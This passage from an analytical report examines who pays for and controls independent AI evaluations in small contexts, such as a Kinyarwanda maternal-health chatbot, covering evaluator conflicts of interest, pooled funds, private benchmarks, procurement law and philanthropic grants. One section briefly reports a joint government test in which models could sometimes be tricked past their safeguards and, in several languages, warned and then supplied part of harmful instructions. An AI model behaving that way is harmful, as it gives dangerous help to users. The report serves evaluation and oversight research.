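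The study covers what developers and evaluators of frontier models, the most capable ones, chose to disclose. It did not measure testing in small contexts. A hospital's test of a sepsis model would not appear in a system card, so the cards can't be used to count such tests. System cards can also omit other outside work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias and privacy, and found that developers' own reporting on those subjects was sparse.

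Still, small deployments probably can't count on these evaluators having time to spare. If the models that attract the most money and attention get only a couple of outside evaluations each, a chatbot for Rwandan health workers is unlikely to get more. Funding is also concentrated, so several evaluators could lose income at once if one large funder changed its priorities.

An evaluator also has a reason to please a developer that pays it. Suppose it charges $100,000 per test and one developer orders four tests a year. A harsh report could cost the evaluator $400,000 the next year if the developer goes elsewhere. To avoid this, it could choose easier questions or describe a serious failure in mild terms, without falsifying a score.

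*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

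A ministry that relies on a test its supplier paid for is in a similar position to those investors. It may be worse off in one way, because mortgage defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings, while bad medical advice can go unnoticed.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that is intended to limit such conflicts. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard. In explaining how it applies AEF-1, SecureBio says that it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also says that it discloses who paid, chooses its own methods and controls its reports' conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they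 cannot make it remove unfavourable findings. Under AEF-1, people should not take part in evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it.

These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular result but not from choosing the evaluator, so an evaluator can still hope that a gentle report will bring more work. The rule on shares also doesn't cover how an evaluating organisation invests its own money. Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, discloses in *Support Us* that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

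*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

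### When deployers pay

A hospital that hires its own evaluator removes the developer's influence over the result. The deployer generally wants to know about faults because it has to deal with them. Some bias may remain, since an official who championed a chatbot may not want to read that it gives dangerous advice.

Vega Health is trying to build a business on this demand. Mark Sendak, who proposed the hub-and-spoke network, founded the company after leaving Duke. Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* describes Vega's marketplace, which started with about a dozen models developed at Duke, including a sepsis detection tool. Vega plans to help health systems choose tools, manage their data and monitor the tools' performance, and it promises to tell customers when to stop using one.

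The company had seven employees and $4 million in initial funding, which Sendak expected to last about two years, implying spending of roughly $2 million a year. Twenty health systems paying $100,000 each would cover that, as would 174 small hospitals each paying $11,500, the earlier estimate of what a hospital would pay for its share of a data scientist. Winning and serving 174 customers is far more work than 20, so it makes sense that Sendak hopes for a few large contracts.

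Once Vega has written its monitoring software for a large health system, it could offer the same software to a small rural hospital at a lower price. The hospital would still have to connect its own records and would still have too few cases to measure the model's accuracy precisely.

Vega sells the tools it monitors, so it is also not a third-party evaluator in the strict sense. If it earns a commission on each tool, advising a hospital to drop one will cost it money. A flat fee for monitoring would reduce that conflict of interest.

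Another way to serve small deployers is to charge large ones extra. Epoch AI, a non-profit, aims to charge its industry partners at least as much as consultants do and spends any profit mainly on its public research. An evaluator could subsidise tests for rural hospitals in the same way. This works as long as the large customers can't get the same service elsewhere, since a competitor that doesn't subsidise anyone could charge them less.

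Demand for independent checks is still weak. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that experts on a panel saw too little interest from industry, and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. Money is flowing to Arena and Vals, but much of their work helps developers improve or promote a model, which can increase sales. An independent check for a clinic mostly prevents harm, and the clinic may never know how much harm it avoided.

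### A fund that pays evaluators without seeing the results

Kalkar and three colleagues propose separating the payer from the evaluator. Their plan concerns independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements in a particular use. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations like theirs might receive money under the plan.

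The law would require AI companies to pay sliding-scale fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees and invite evaluators to submit plans, and a committee with fixed terms would assign the work. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. For an AI tutor used in schools, for example, the committee would look for an evaluator with experience in AI and education.

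The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed stages, such as finishing data collection or submitting the final assessment. It wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward or punish an evaluator for them. The full report would go to the company and to an oversight body that licenses evaluators and reviews their work. Payment and findings would not be completely separate, because the administrator would be part of the oversight body and would use its quality reviews to choose evaluators for later jobs. Someone would have to make sure that the reviewers judged the quality of the work and not how welcome its conclusions were.

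Compulsory fees have a precedent in the United States, where public companies have had to fund the board that oversees their auditors ever since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Voluntary arrangements are less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. The trust protects the board from day-to-day pressure, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

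In an earlier proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each leading developer voluntarily contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The clinical test in the worked budget costs $33,000 a year, so $10 million could pay for about 300 such tests for a year.

A pooled fund is therefore the only one of these arrangements that could easily afford to test a context with few buyers. The administrator could spend a large developer's fees on a Kinyarwanda test even if the developer expected to earn nothing in Rwanda. Whether it would do so depends on the fund's rules. Koivula and Tlaie designed theirs around severe risks from the most powerful models. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluations to cover everyday uses as well, and would set aside part of the money for training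 and for reusable methods open to anyone. But they also expect organisations that adopt AI to contribute as the system grows, so a small hospital could pay a fee without being high enough on the list to get a test.

National borders are another obstacle, because a United States legislature that forced companies to pay would probably want the money spent on products used by Americans. A fund for evaluations in African contexts might also struggle to find evaluators to hire. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no documented organisation with dedicated computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate to evaluate AI systems in African contexts. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate but no dedicated computing on the public record.

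*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also argues that project funding can produce good evaluations without sustaining an organisation that tracks a model across updates. Kalkar and colleagues' fund could have the same weakness, since it would pay evaluators by the job and offer only time-limited grants. A team in Kigali might complete an excellent test and then have to let its linguists go while it waited for the next job. Longer contracts would help, but they would make it harder for the fund to replace a poor evaluator.

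Nobody has yet set up a system like this for AI, but it has some support among developers. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

### Who should see the questions

Whoever pays, someone has to decide whether to publish the test items. A clinic may want to read them before it trusts the score, but developers can train on anything public. Truong and colleagues give an example from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from a competition website and none of ten recent ones, probably because it had memorised the older solutions.

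One proposal is to keep a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, but publish an account of what the test is meant to measure and evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise tests face recognition software on images that the vendors never see, and publishes the results.

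A clinic can learn only some of what it needs to know from a test's public design. It can see, for example, that the test covers bleeding in pregnancy, but not whether the reference answer follows Rwanda's current guidelines. To check this, a few local doctors could inspect the private items under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinion.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret than exam questions, because testing a commercial model normally means sending every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. Evaluators can hold questions in reserve and rotate them, as the industry group MLCommons does with its AILuminate benchmark. At $25 a question, a reserve of 500 would add $12,500 to the cost of the clinical test. Google DeepMind researchers have also described an arrangement in which Google can't see an evaluator's prompts, according to MINT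 Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Keeping a test secret does not guarantee that it measures what users need. Dave and colleagues, including Truong and Wang, used a simulation to explore what happens when benchmarks go private. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Six simulated developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product development. Each developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (tasks with many steps). A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus random noise. The developers can't see the exact weights, so they estimate them from past scores and adjust their spending.

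The simulated consumers choose a developer partly by its benchmark scores, but their satisfaction depends on its real abilities and on what they need. Dave and colleagues measure the gap between a benchmark's score and consumers' satisfaction, giving more weight to consumers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark tests.

A simplified example with two abilities shows why going private can help or hurt. Suppose a model scores 90 for reasoning and 60 for communication. Its users care 40% about reasoning and 60% about communication, so their satisfaction is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60, or 72.

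| Version of the benchmark | Weight on reasoning | Weight on communication | Score | Gap from satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 20% | 84 | 12 |
| Private, closer to users' needs | 50% | 50% | 75 | 3 |
| Private, further from users' needs | 95% | 5% | 88.5 | 16.5 |

This is why, in the simulation, private items narrowed the gap on most of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on a few.

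Dave and colleagues chose how the private weights would differ from the public ones, and another reasonable choice could change how many benchmarks improve, so the result is a hypothesis to test on real benchmarks, not a forecast. They ran the simulation enough times for statistics when the organisations followed fixed rules, but too few times to show reliably how often an outcome occurs when language models made the organisations' decisions. Each developer has a single level of communication for all consumers, so the simulation can't represent a chatbot that is fluent in English and poor in Kinyarwanda.

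An evaluator can reduce the risk that its private questions reward the wrong abilities by writing one set of questions and splitting it at random. With 1,000 clinical questions, it could publish 700 for clinics to inspect and keep 300 private. Both parts would test much the same mix of skills, so a model that did far better on the public part would probably have trained on it. SecureBio regularly makes this kind of comparison. With the 700/300 split, if a model gets about 80% right, a difference of more than 5 or 6 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. With only 250 questions split in the same proportions, that threshold rises to about 11 points, so a small test could miss a good deal of contamination.

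## What governments can build, buy and require

A government can pay for a test that will never earn back its cost. It has three ways to get AI tested for a small deployment context. If it builds the test itself, taxpayers pay. If it buys AI only from suppliers that show local test results, the supplier pays first and usually recovers the money by charging more. If it makes testing a legal condition of selling or using a system, developers and deployers pay, including those that never do business with the state.

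### Building and hosting tests

A public body can maintain a set of tests for local languages, as AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, does with SEA-HELM for South-East Asia. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tests with Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers helped to plan and write them, and the team used text originally written in each language where it could. To adapt an English test of how well models follow instructions, the team had to drop some questions, such as those about changing capital letters, which Thai does not have.

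By September 2026 AI Singapore had added Malay, Burmese and a new safety test to its evaluations, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). It had also started running each model eight times instead of once, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A public leaderboard shows the scores by language, which is useful because the averages hide large differences. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super averaged 49 out of 100 across the seven languages, but scored 71 in Indonesian and 5 in Burmese.

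AI Singapore then adapted that model to the region, raising its Burmese score to 31 and its Tamil score from 22 to 56. This supports Daniel and colleagues' argument that a benchmark can help improve products as well as measure them. But AI Singapore writes the test, runs it and builds some of the models on the leaderboard, so a ministry choosing between one of those models and a commercial rival would have good reason to ask someone else to repeat the test.

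SEA-HELM still leaves most small contexts untested, as South-East Asia has more than 1,000 languages. In 2025 Susanto and colleagues named Khmer, Lao and Burmese as candidates for the next round, and of these only Burmese had been added by September 2026. None of SEA-HELM's eight skill categories is medical or legal, so a Thai clinic would still have to test medical advice separately, as would a clinic relying on IndQA.

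India's BHASHINI programme, launched in 2022, includes tests in a larger public service. Its main purpose is to supply translation and speech tools for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and its ULCA platform hosts benchmarks alongside datasets and models. A test attached to a service that people use every day may be safer from budget cuts than a separate research project, but the state then has a stake in the scores, as in Singapore.

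The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce for which the government announced £100 million in 2023, far more than any small deployer could spend. It helps other evaluators mostly through its software. Its Inspect toolkit, free since 2024, handles routine work such as sending questions to models and recording scores. Free software saves a local project little, because engineering is a small part of the budget. In the worked budget for a clinical test, it made up $10,000 of the $165,000 total, or 6%, and most of the rest paid clinicians to write questions and grade answers.

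### Nine governments, ten languages

National AI institutes have tried sharing that human work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, though some translations covered only part of the set. They tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse to help with crime or privacy violations, and whether users could trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

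Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and each institute checked the answers in one to three of them. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the rate of acceptable answers stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English rate. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues concluded that AI graders were promising but that people still had to check such mixed answers.

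The exercise produced up to 14,000 answers. Having people read all of them would cost about $21,000 at the worked budget's rate of $1.50 per answer, a small sum for nine governments. The institutes also released the prompts through Moonshot, an open testing toolkit, so others can reuse them. But most results came from a single run with few annotators per language, and newer models have long since replaced the two they tested.

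Joint testing exercises have been harder to repeat than to start. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found three published between November 2024 and July 2025, and none after that. It also found that participants had very different roles. Kenya's institute annotated answers in the multilingual exercise, then wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, which tested agents. There is no record of it running the models in either exercise. Canada is much richer and also has no documented model runs, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

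This matters if Kenya wants to try its fraud tasks on next year's models. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $1.84 per attempt to test agents, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would cost $1,840. Kenya would also need the software, staff who can run it, and a reliable way to score the results. Scoring is an obstacle because the automated graders in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

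### Writing tests into contracts

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that almost accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI platform it was buying, even though the school had its own AI governance experts. Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. A small hospital with no lawyer on staff might not notice such a clause or have the bargaining power to remove it.

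US federal agencies have more protection. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo on buying AI, M-25-22. As Ho and colleagues explain, it requires contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation, and it bans terms that stop an agency from sharing a vendor's testing methods and results internally. It also calls for quality-assurance plans with measurable outcomes. A companion memo requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it. Older procurement rules require contractors to keep evidence that their products meet the terms of the contract.

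However, a clause that requires local test results without specifying the test can waste money. Suppose three companies bid to supply the maternal-health chatbot, and each writes its own 1,000-question test at the $35,000 build cost in the worked budget. Together they spend $105,000, and the ministry gets three scores it can't compare. If the ministry writes one test for $35,000 and pays $1,500 to grade each bidder's answers, it spends $39,500 and can rank all three. The contract should require suppliers to take the buyer's test and retake it after major updates.

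The buyer also has to choose the right measure. The US Department of Homeland Security uses a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. In a budget document, the department reported beating every target for the system, including those for uptime and the value of drugs seized. Ho and colleagues point out that none of the targets covered accuracy or false alarms. A useful clause for the chatbot would specify, for example, the share of pregnancy danger signs it must recognise in Kinyarwanda.

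Someone then has to read the results. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation, and a town council may have none. The memos cover only federal agencies, so a school district or county hospital has to negotiate its own terms.

Governments can also buy evaluations. Stanford's RegLab, a research group, worked with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor to test a generative AI tool that helps staff gather facts about benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results were better than the historical record. But a randomised trial with a control group over the same period found no time savings, which a satisfaction survey would not have shown. Other states handle similar claims, so it makes sense for a national department to help pay for such a trial.

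### Making local testing compulsory

The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to require testing by law. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or public benefits, and some AI in medical devices. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use them, as far as the intended purpose makes this necessary. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet this requirement if its developer has trained and tested it on data from that setting.

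A company selling essay-marking software to Estonian schools would therefore have trouble relying only on essays by pupils in Lisbon. But the Act does not require a separate test for every language or region, and much depends on the intended purpose the company declares. The company can limit that purpose to the places where it has evidence. This is more honest than selling an untested product everywhere, but it could leave Estonian schools without a product.

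Whether a company would leave depends on how many customers can share the fixed cost. The table uses the earlier example's assumption that each customer brings in $5,000 of profit over five years, before subtracting the cost of testing.

| Who writes and maintains the test | Each supplier's cost over five years | Customers it needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier | $97,500 | 20 |
| Eight suppliers together | $18,750 | 4 |
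| The government | $7,500 | 2 |

A supplier with only 12 customers would earn $60,000 and could not afford to write its own test. It could stay in the market by charging each customer another $625 a year, which might be easier if the law required testing, because no rival could undercut it by skipping the test. If the customers couldn't pay, the supplier would leave. A government that requires testing in a small market can reduce this risk by supplying the test, so that the supplier pays only for grading and taxpayers cover the other $90,000.

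The EU has faced a similar problem with medical devices. In 2023 it gave manufacturers several more years to meet stricter rules, partly because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. Guidance issued in 2024 lets makers of devices for rare conditions start selling them with limited clinical evidence if they collect more afterwards. A regulator could treat AI in small contexts the same way, but only where early mistakes are easy to spot and reverse, which rules out uses such as advising pregnant women.

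The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox, where a company can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Small companies can generally take part for free. Separately, the EU and its member states have put more than €220 million into testing facilities for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. A sandbox gives a company legal guidance and a safe place to experiment, but it doesn't automatically provide test questions, such as a set of 1,000 medical questions in Estonian, and someone still has to pay for those.

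An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need were late. Until the duties start, an Estonian school that wants local results will have to ask for them in its contract.

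A legal requirement can also lose its value if companies meet it with a test that is no longer reliable. If a company uses benchmark scores to show compliance, Esposito and Zhang recommend that it disclose when the test was last updated, whether anyone has checked it for contamination, and who wrote the hardest questions.

### Choosing who should develop a test

A government that funds a test must also decide who should write it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four options. A public AI institute can write the test alone, which protects secret information but is expensive. It can work with outside experts it hires, which requires more coordination. It can give grants to independent groups, which encourages new ideas but gives the institute less control over quality. Or it can leave the work to AI companies, which have the most expertise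 but an obvious conflict of interest.

Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who can develop a given test, then which of them is most suitable. Their examples concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, but their criteria also work for the Kinyarwanda maternal-health chatbot.

| Criterion | How it applies to the chatbot | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The writers must know maternal care and Rwanda's guidelines | Rwandan clinicians |
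| Sensitive information | The test needs no state secrets | Nobody in particular |
| Urgency | High if health workers already use chatbots | A team that already has suitable questions |
| Incentive to prevent harm | The developer earns little by finding faults | The health ministry |
| Access to the model | Ordinary queries are enough | Nobody in particular |
| Cost | $35,000 to build | The ministry or a donor |
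| Skill in testing methods | The test needs a sound sample and scoring guide | A university or specialist evaluator |
| Ease of checking | Other clinicians can re-mark some answers | Outside groups, since the ministry can check their work |

The second option, joint development, looks best here. The ministry could hire a Rwandan university team and supply clinicians who know the current guidelines. The team could start from the 802 questions about mothers and newborns that Rutunda and colleagues collected from health workers. The developer would provide access to the chatbot but would not write or grade the test. A grant to the university alone would be simpler, but the ministry might not trust the resulting test enough to use it when buying chatbots.

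The framework is less helpful once the test is built, because it covers developing a test rather than maintaining one. In the worked budget, 79% of the money goes on work after the build. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments might subsidise evaluators for the next two to four years and then mostly oversee a private market. That could work for cybersecurity, which has many wealthy customers. The 40 clinics and ministries seem unlikely to support such a market, so public money for the chatbot test would probably have to continue for as long as people used the chatbot.

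### Legal advice that changes from county to county

In law, the number of small contexts can grow quickly. State and local rules both govern evictions in the United States, so a chatbot's answer to a tenant may be right in one county and wrong in the next. Guha, Zhang and colleagues observe in *There is no free benchmark* that a thorough test might need to cover every county, every year. If a lawyer charging $100 an hour spent ten minutes a year checking each of 50 answers for each county, the annual cost would be about $830 per county, or $2.6 million for the country's 3,100 or so counties. Checking each state's law once and then only the local differences would cost far less.

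Guha and colleagues contrast this too sharply with medicine, where an X-ray that shows pneumonia in California also shows it in Alabama. Epic's first sepsis model gave very different results in different hospitals, even though sepsis is the same disease everywhere. Guha and colleagues' broader argument for public tests of legal AI is stronger, because it is based on what each of the other possible providers would leave out.

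Companies that sell legal AI can choose tests that make their products look good. Academic researchers found that a Thomson Reuters research tool gave false or unsupported answers to 33% of their questions. The company responded that it had found an error rate of 10% in its internal testing, but outsiders couldn't explain the difference because they couldn't see the company's questions. Law firms know which tasks matter, but they compete for clients and would rather keep useful results to themselves. Academics have less reason to withhold results, but they often can't get access to the products, and they earn little credit for repeating an old test on a new product. Governments have a duty to the public but usually lack the technical staff.

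Guha and colleagues propose a different plan for each of three budgets. With plenty of money, an independent body would write private tests and run them regularly, as NIST has done for face recognition since 1994. With roughly a tenth as much, a coordinator would bring together law firms, developers, academics and public bodies. With a tenth of that, a funder would give small grants for the most urgent questions, starting with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer.

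That last priority makes sense for small contexts in general. A large law firm can pay someone to check its software, but a tenant asking a free chatbot about an eviction notice can't. Public defenders and legal aid offices also don't compete for clients as law firms do, so they have less reason to hide what they learn. The grants would need to pay for rerunning existing tests as well as for new ones.

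### Budget cuts, conflicts and borders

Public funding can disappear after an election. Ho and colleagues describe a US government office that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 and no longer exists under the second Trump administration. NIST piloted a programme for testing AI in realistic settings, but after the government reorganised the AI institute involved, there was no public evidence that the planned next stages were going ahead. An agency can also shrink its evaluation plan even where the law requires one. The US Department of Labor's plan for 2023–24 listed 26 projects, and its plan for 2026 lists two.

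Legislation is harder to reverse than a memo, but it needs funding. A bipartisan US commission recommended letting agencies set aside a small part of their programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress left this out of the law it passed in 2018. Campaigners have since proposed setting aside 1%. At that rate, a health programme with a $3.3 million annual budget could cover the clinical test's annual cost of $33,000. The funding would also last as long as the programme, so it would suit a test better than a three-year research grant would.

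Political priorities can distort a test without ending it. A government may care more about national security than about clinics, or prefer the majority's language to a minority's. Giving a funding body fixed criteria, such as the number of people at risk and the lack of other funding, would make neglect easier to see, though a determined minister could still change the criteria.

Governments also often buy the software being evaluated, and a ministry that has promised shorter queues may not want to learn that its new system rejects valid claims. The US Social Security Administration's performance plan set a target of 215 days for processing disability claims and promoted automation as a way to reduce delays, but Ho and colleagues found that it included almost nothing on measuring the accuracy of the automated steps. A national audit office or a university could hold the test questions and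 publish the results, so that the department using the software would not be evaluating it alone.

Languages pose a different problem because they cross borders. Kenya, Tanzania and several other countries could use the same Swahili test, and each might wait for another to pay. Governments don't always wait, since Singapore has paid for tests in Burmese, which is not one of its official languages. But the joint exercises also covered Telugu, and no Indian institute took part, so the government with the most reason to keep the Telugu test up to date was left out. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of a common language test and each add questions on its own clinical guidelines. If one country stopped paying, the others would lose its contribution but could keep the questions.

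Public spending might also replace money that companies would have spent anyway. This is a serious concern for Hindi, where OpenAI has already paid for a cultural benchmark, but less so for the clinical test, which no developer has a commercial reason to fund. Public funders can limit this by starting with contexts that no company has tested. They should worry more that hospitals will stop testing AI on their own patients because a national test exists. A national test can't set each hospital's alert threshold, so a government that pays for one may also have to help small hospitals with local testing.

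## How philanthropy chooses and funds evaluations

A foundation can also pay for a test in any country, even if the test will never earn back its cost. In the earlier example, it can count the clinical test's full $240,000 benefit to the 40 deployers, but it has to ask whether the $165,000 cost would do more good if spent on vaccines.

### How a grant works

A funder usually picks a region or sector, publishes a call for proposals and chooses among the applicants. It then pays the winners for a fixed term and expects them to produce something anyone can use, such as an open dataset. For example, *Center for Global Development* (Gates Foundation, 2025), a public grant record, lists a 19-month grant of $803,714, starting in August 2025, for a Washington think tank to develop and promote tools for assessing AI in poorer countries.

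This arrangement suits building an evaluation. A team can estimate what 1,000 clinical questions will cost and when it will finish them, and the funder can check that the questions exist. Open access also lets clinics use the test even if they couldn't afford a licence.

Fixed-term grants are a poor fit for rerunning and correcting evaluations, because that work has no end date. Some funders ask applicants to solve this themselves. The Lacuna Fund (2020), which paid for datasets in African languages, required proposals for its largest grants ($100,000 to $250,000) to demonstrate "sustainability beyond the grant period", but the requirement didn't come with money for work after the grant ended.

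### LINGUA Africa

LINGUA Africa is a recent example of this kind of grant-making. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub opened the call for applications in May 2026 and closed it on 15 June. They offered cash and credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud computing services. Applicants could exceed Microsoft's suggested limits with a strong justification.

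| Category | Cash, up to | Computing credits, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Creating datasets | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developing models, benchmarks or other tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Using language technology in a real setting | $250,000 | $400,000 |

Credits are valuable to a team training a speech model but much less useful for the clinical test, because running ten models through its 1,000 questions would cost less than $1,000 at the prices quoted earlier. A team with $100,000 in credits could cover that many times over but might still have no money to pay a nurse who speaks Kinyarwanda.

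The funders announced 26 awards in August, and none of the project titles Microsoft lists mentions a benchmark or an evaluation. Some of the projects may still produce one, since a team that collects recordings often sets some aside for testing. But proposals for benchmarks had to compete with proposals for models and other tools in the same category, and Microsoft's summary of the winners emphasises datasets, speech technology and practical applications.

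Four of the projects cover Kinyarwanda, and three of those concern health. All three could use the same test of medical advice. If they evenly split the $35,000 build cost in the worked budget, each would pay less than $12,000.

The published terms don't cover maintenance either. The call sets no grant length and mentions no money for reruns or corrections. Individual grant agreements may provide more, but an applicant reading the call would have had little reason to ask for a maintainer's salary.

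Supported projects are also expected to release openly licensed resources. This helps anyone building a Luganda speech tool, but it conflicts with keeping test items private. A funder could easily resolve this by letting each team hold back a small part of its data and asking a university to run tests on it. For example, Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India. Holding back one hour in every thousand would make a test set of 150 hours, more than twice the 61 hours that Ashungafac and colleagues used for 12 languages.

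### What an acceptance rate of 3% means

LINGUA Africa received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Masakhane selected 26, so the acceptance rate was at most about 3.3%.

Rates this low also occur outside Africa. Multilingual by Design (2026), a fund that six foundations set up for AI tools in American classrooms, drew more than 180 applications and made three awards of $350,000, a rate of under 2%. Each award went to a team that paired an education organisation with a technology partner, so the rate is closer to 3% if both partners had applied separately. Masakhane's 2025 call made four awards from 93 shortlisted applicants, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*. That is 4.3% of the shortlist, so the rate among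 all applicants was probably lower.

LINGUA Africa rejected at least 774 proposals, but neither that number nor the acceptance rate shows how much need went unmet, because nobody has published how many of the rejected proposals were good. Assuming an average of $100,000 per worthwhile project, the shortfall would be about $3.9 million if one rejected proposal in twenty deserved funding, and about $15.5 million if one in five did.

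The rate is even less informative about evaluations. Applicants propose what they think a funder wants, and this call offered the most money for putting tools into use. A district clinic that badly needs a test may have no one who can write a proposal, or may never hear about the call. The funders could settle part of the question by publishing how many proposals in each category passed their quality review and how many included a benchmark.

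### A pledge, a commitment and a contract

Donors have since announced much larger sums. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives the rough split as 40% for education, 40% for health care, 10% for agriculture and 10% for a "digital foundation" that includes datasets in neglected languages. Evaluation has no share of its own. Some of the health and education money may well pay for tests, but a donor that plans only by sector can easily forget them. One percent of the pledge, $10 million, would pay for 60 tests like the clinical one for five years.

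The pledge is a large sum for a charity, equal each year to about 6% of the $9 billion annual payout that the Gates Foundation (2026) has adopted. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, conceded that the sums are a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their own products (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*).

Six days later the foundation and 59 other signatories announced a joint commitment to help an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages use AI in their own language and voice within five years. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists four areas of work: open data, benchmarks that track progress, working tools, and safe ways of reaching people. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation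 and Masakhane. Two others, AI Singapore and BHASHINI, already run public tests or host benchmarks.

The benchmark plan is promising because the signatories say they should "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". If the large developers reported results in 100 more languages with every new model, small deployers could do a first screening of models for free. But the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which the signatories endorsed, contains no sums of money, and much of it describes what they "intend" to do. They gave themselves a year to work out the coalition's structure and governance. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and that the Gates Foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps.

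| Announcement | Money stated | Period | Place of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation grant to the Center for Global Development | $803,714 | 19 months | The purpose of the grant |
| Gates Foundation AI pledge | At least $1 billion | 2 years | No separate share |
| Joint language commitment | None | 5 years | One of four areas of work |

Only the grant in the first row has a stated recipient, amount and purpose. The public pledge covers total spending, so the foundation can keep it without funding any benchmarks. Adding up every announcement in this field can also overstate the funding, because the same grant can count towards more than one of them.

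The language goal does not specify how well a tool has to work before someone counts as able to use it. In one example from the foundation, a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water had broken as "thrown away water". A chatbot that made this mistake might still hold a fluent conversation in Chichewa and pass a general language test. The threshold therefore matters, and the group that has to choose it includes some of the companies whose products the benchmarks will measure. It would be sensible for organisations that sell no models to set it instead.

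### Good answers and useful services

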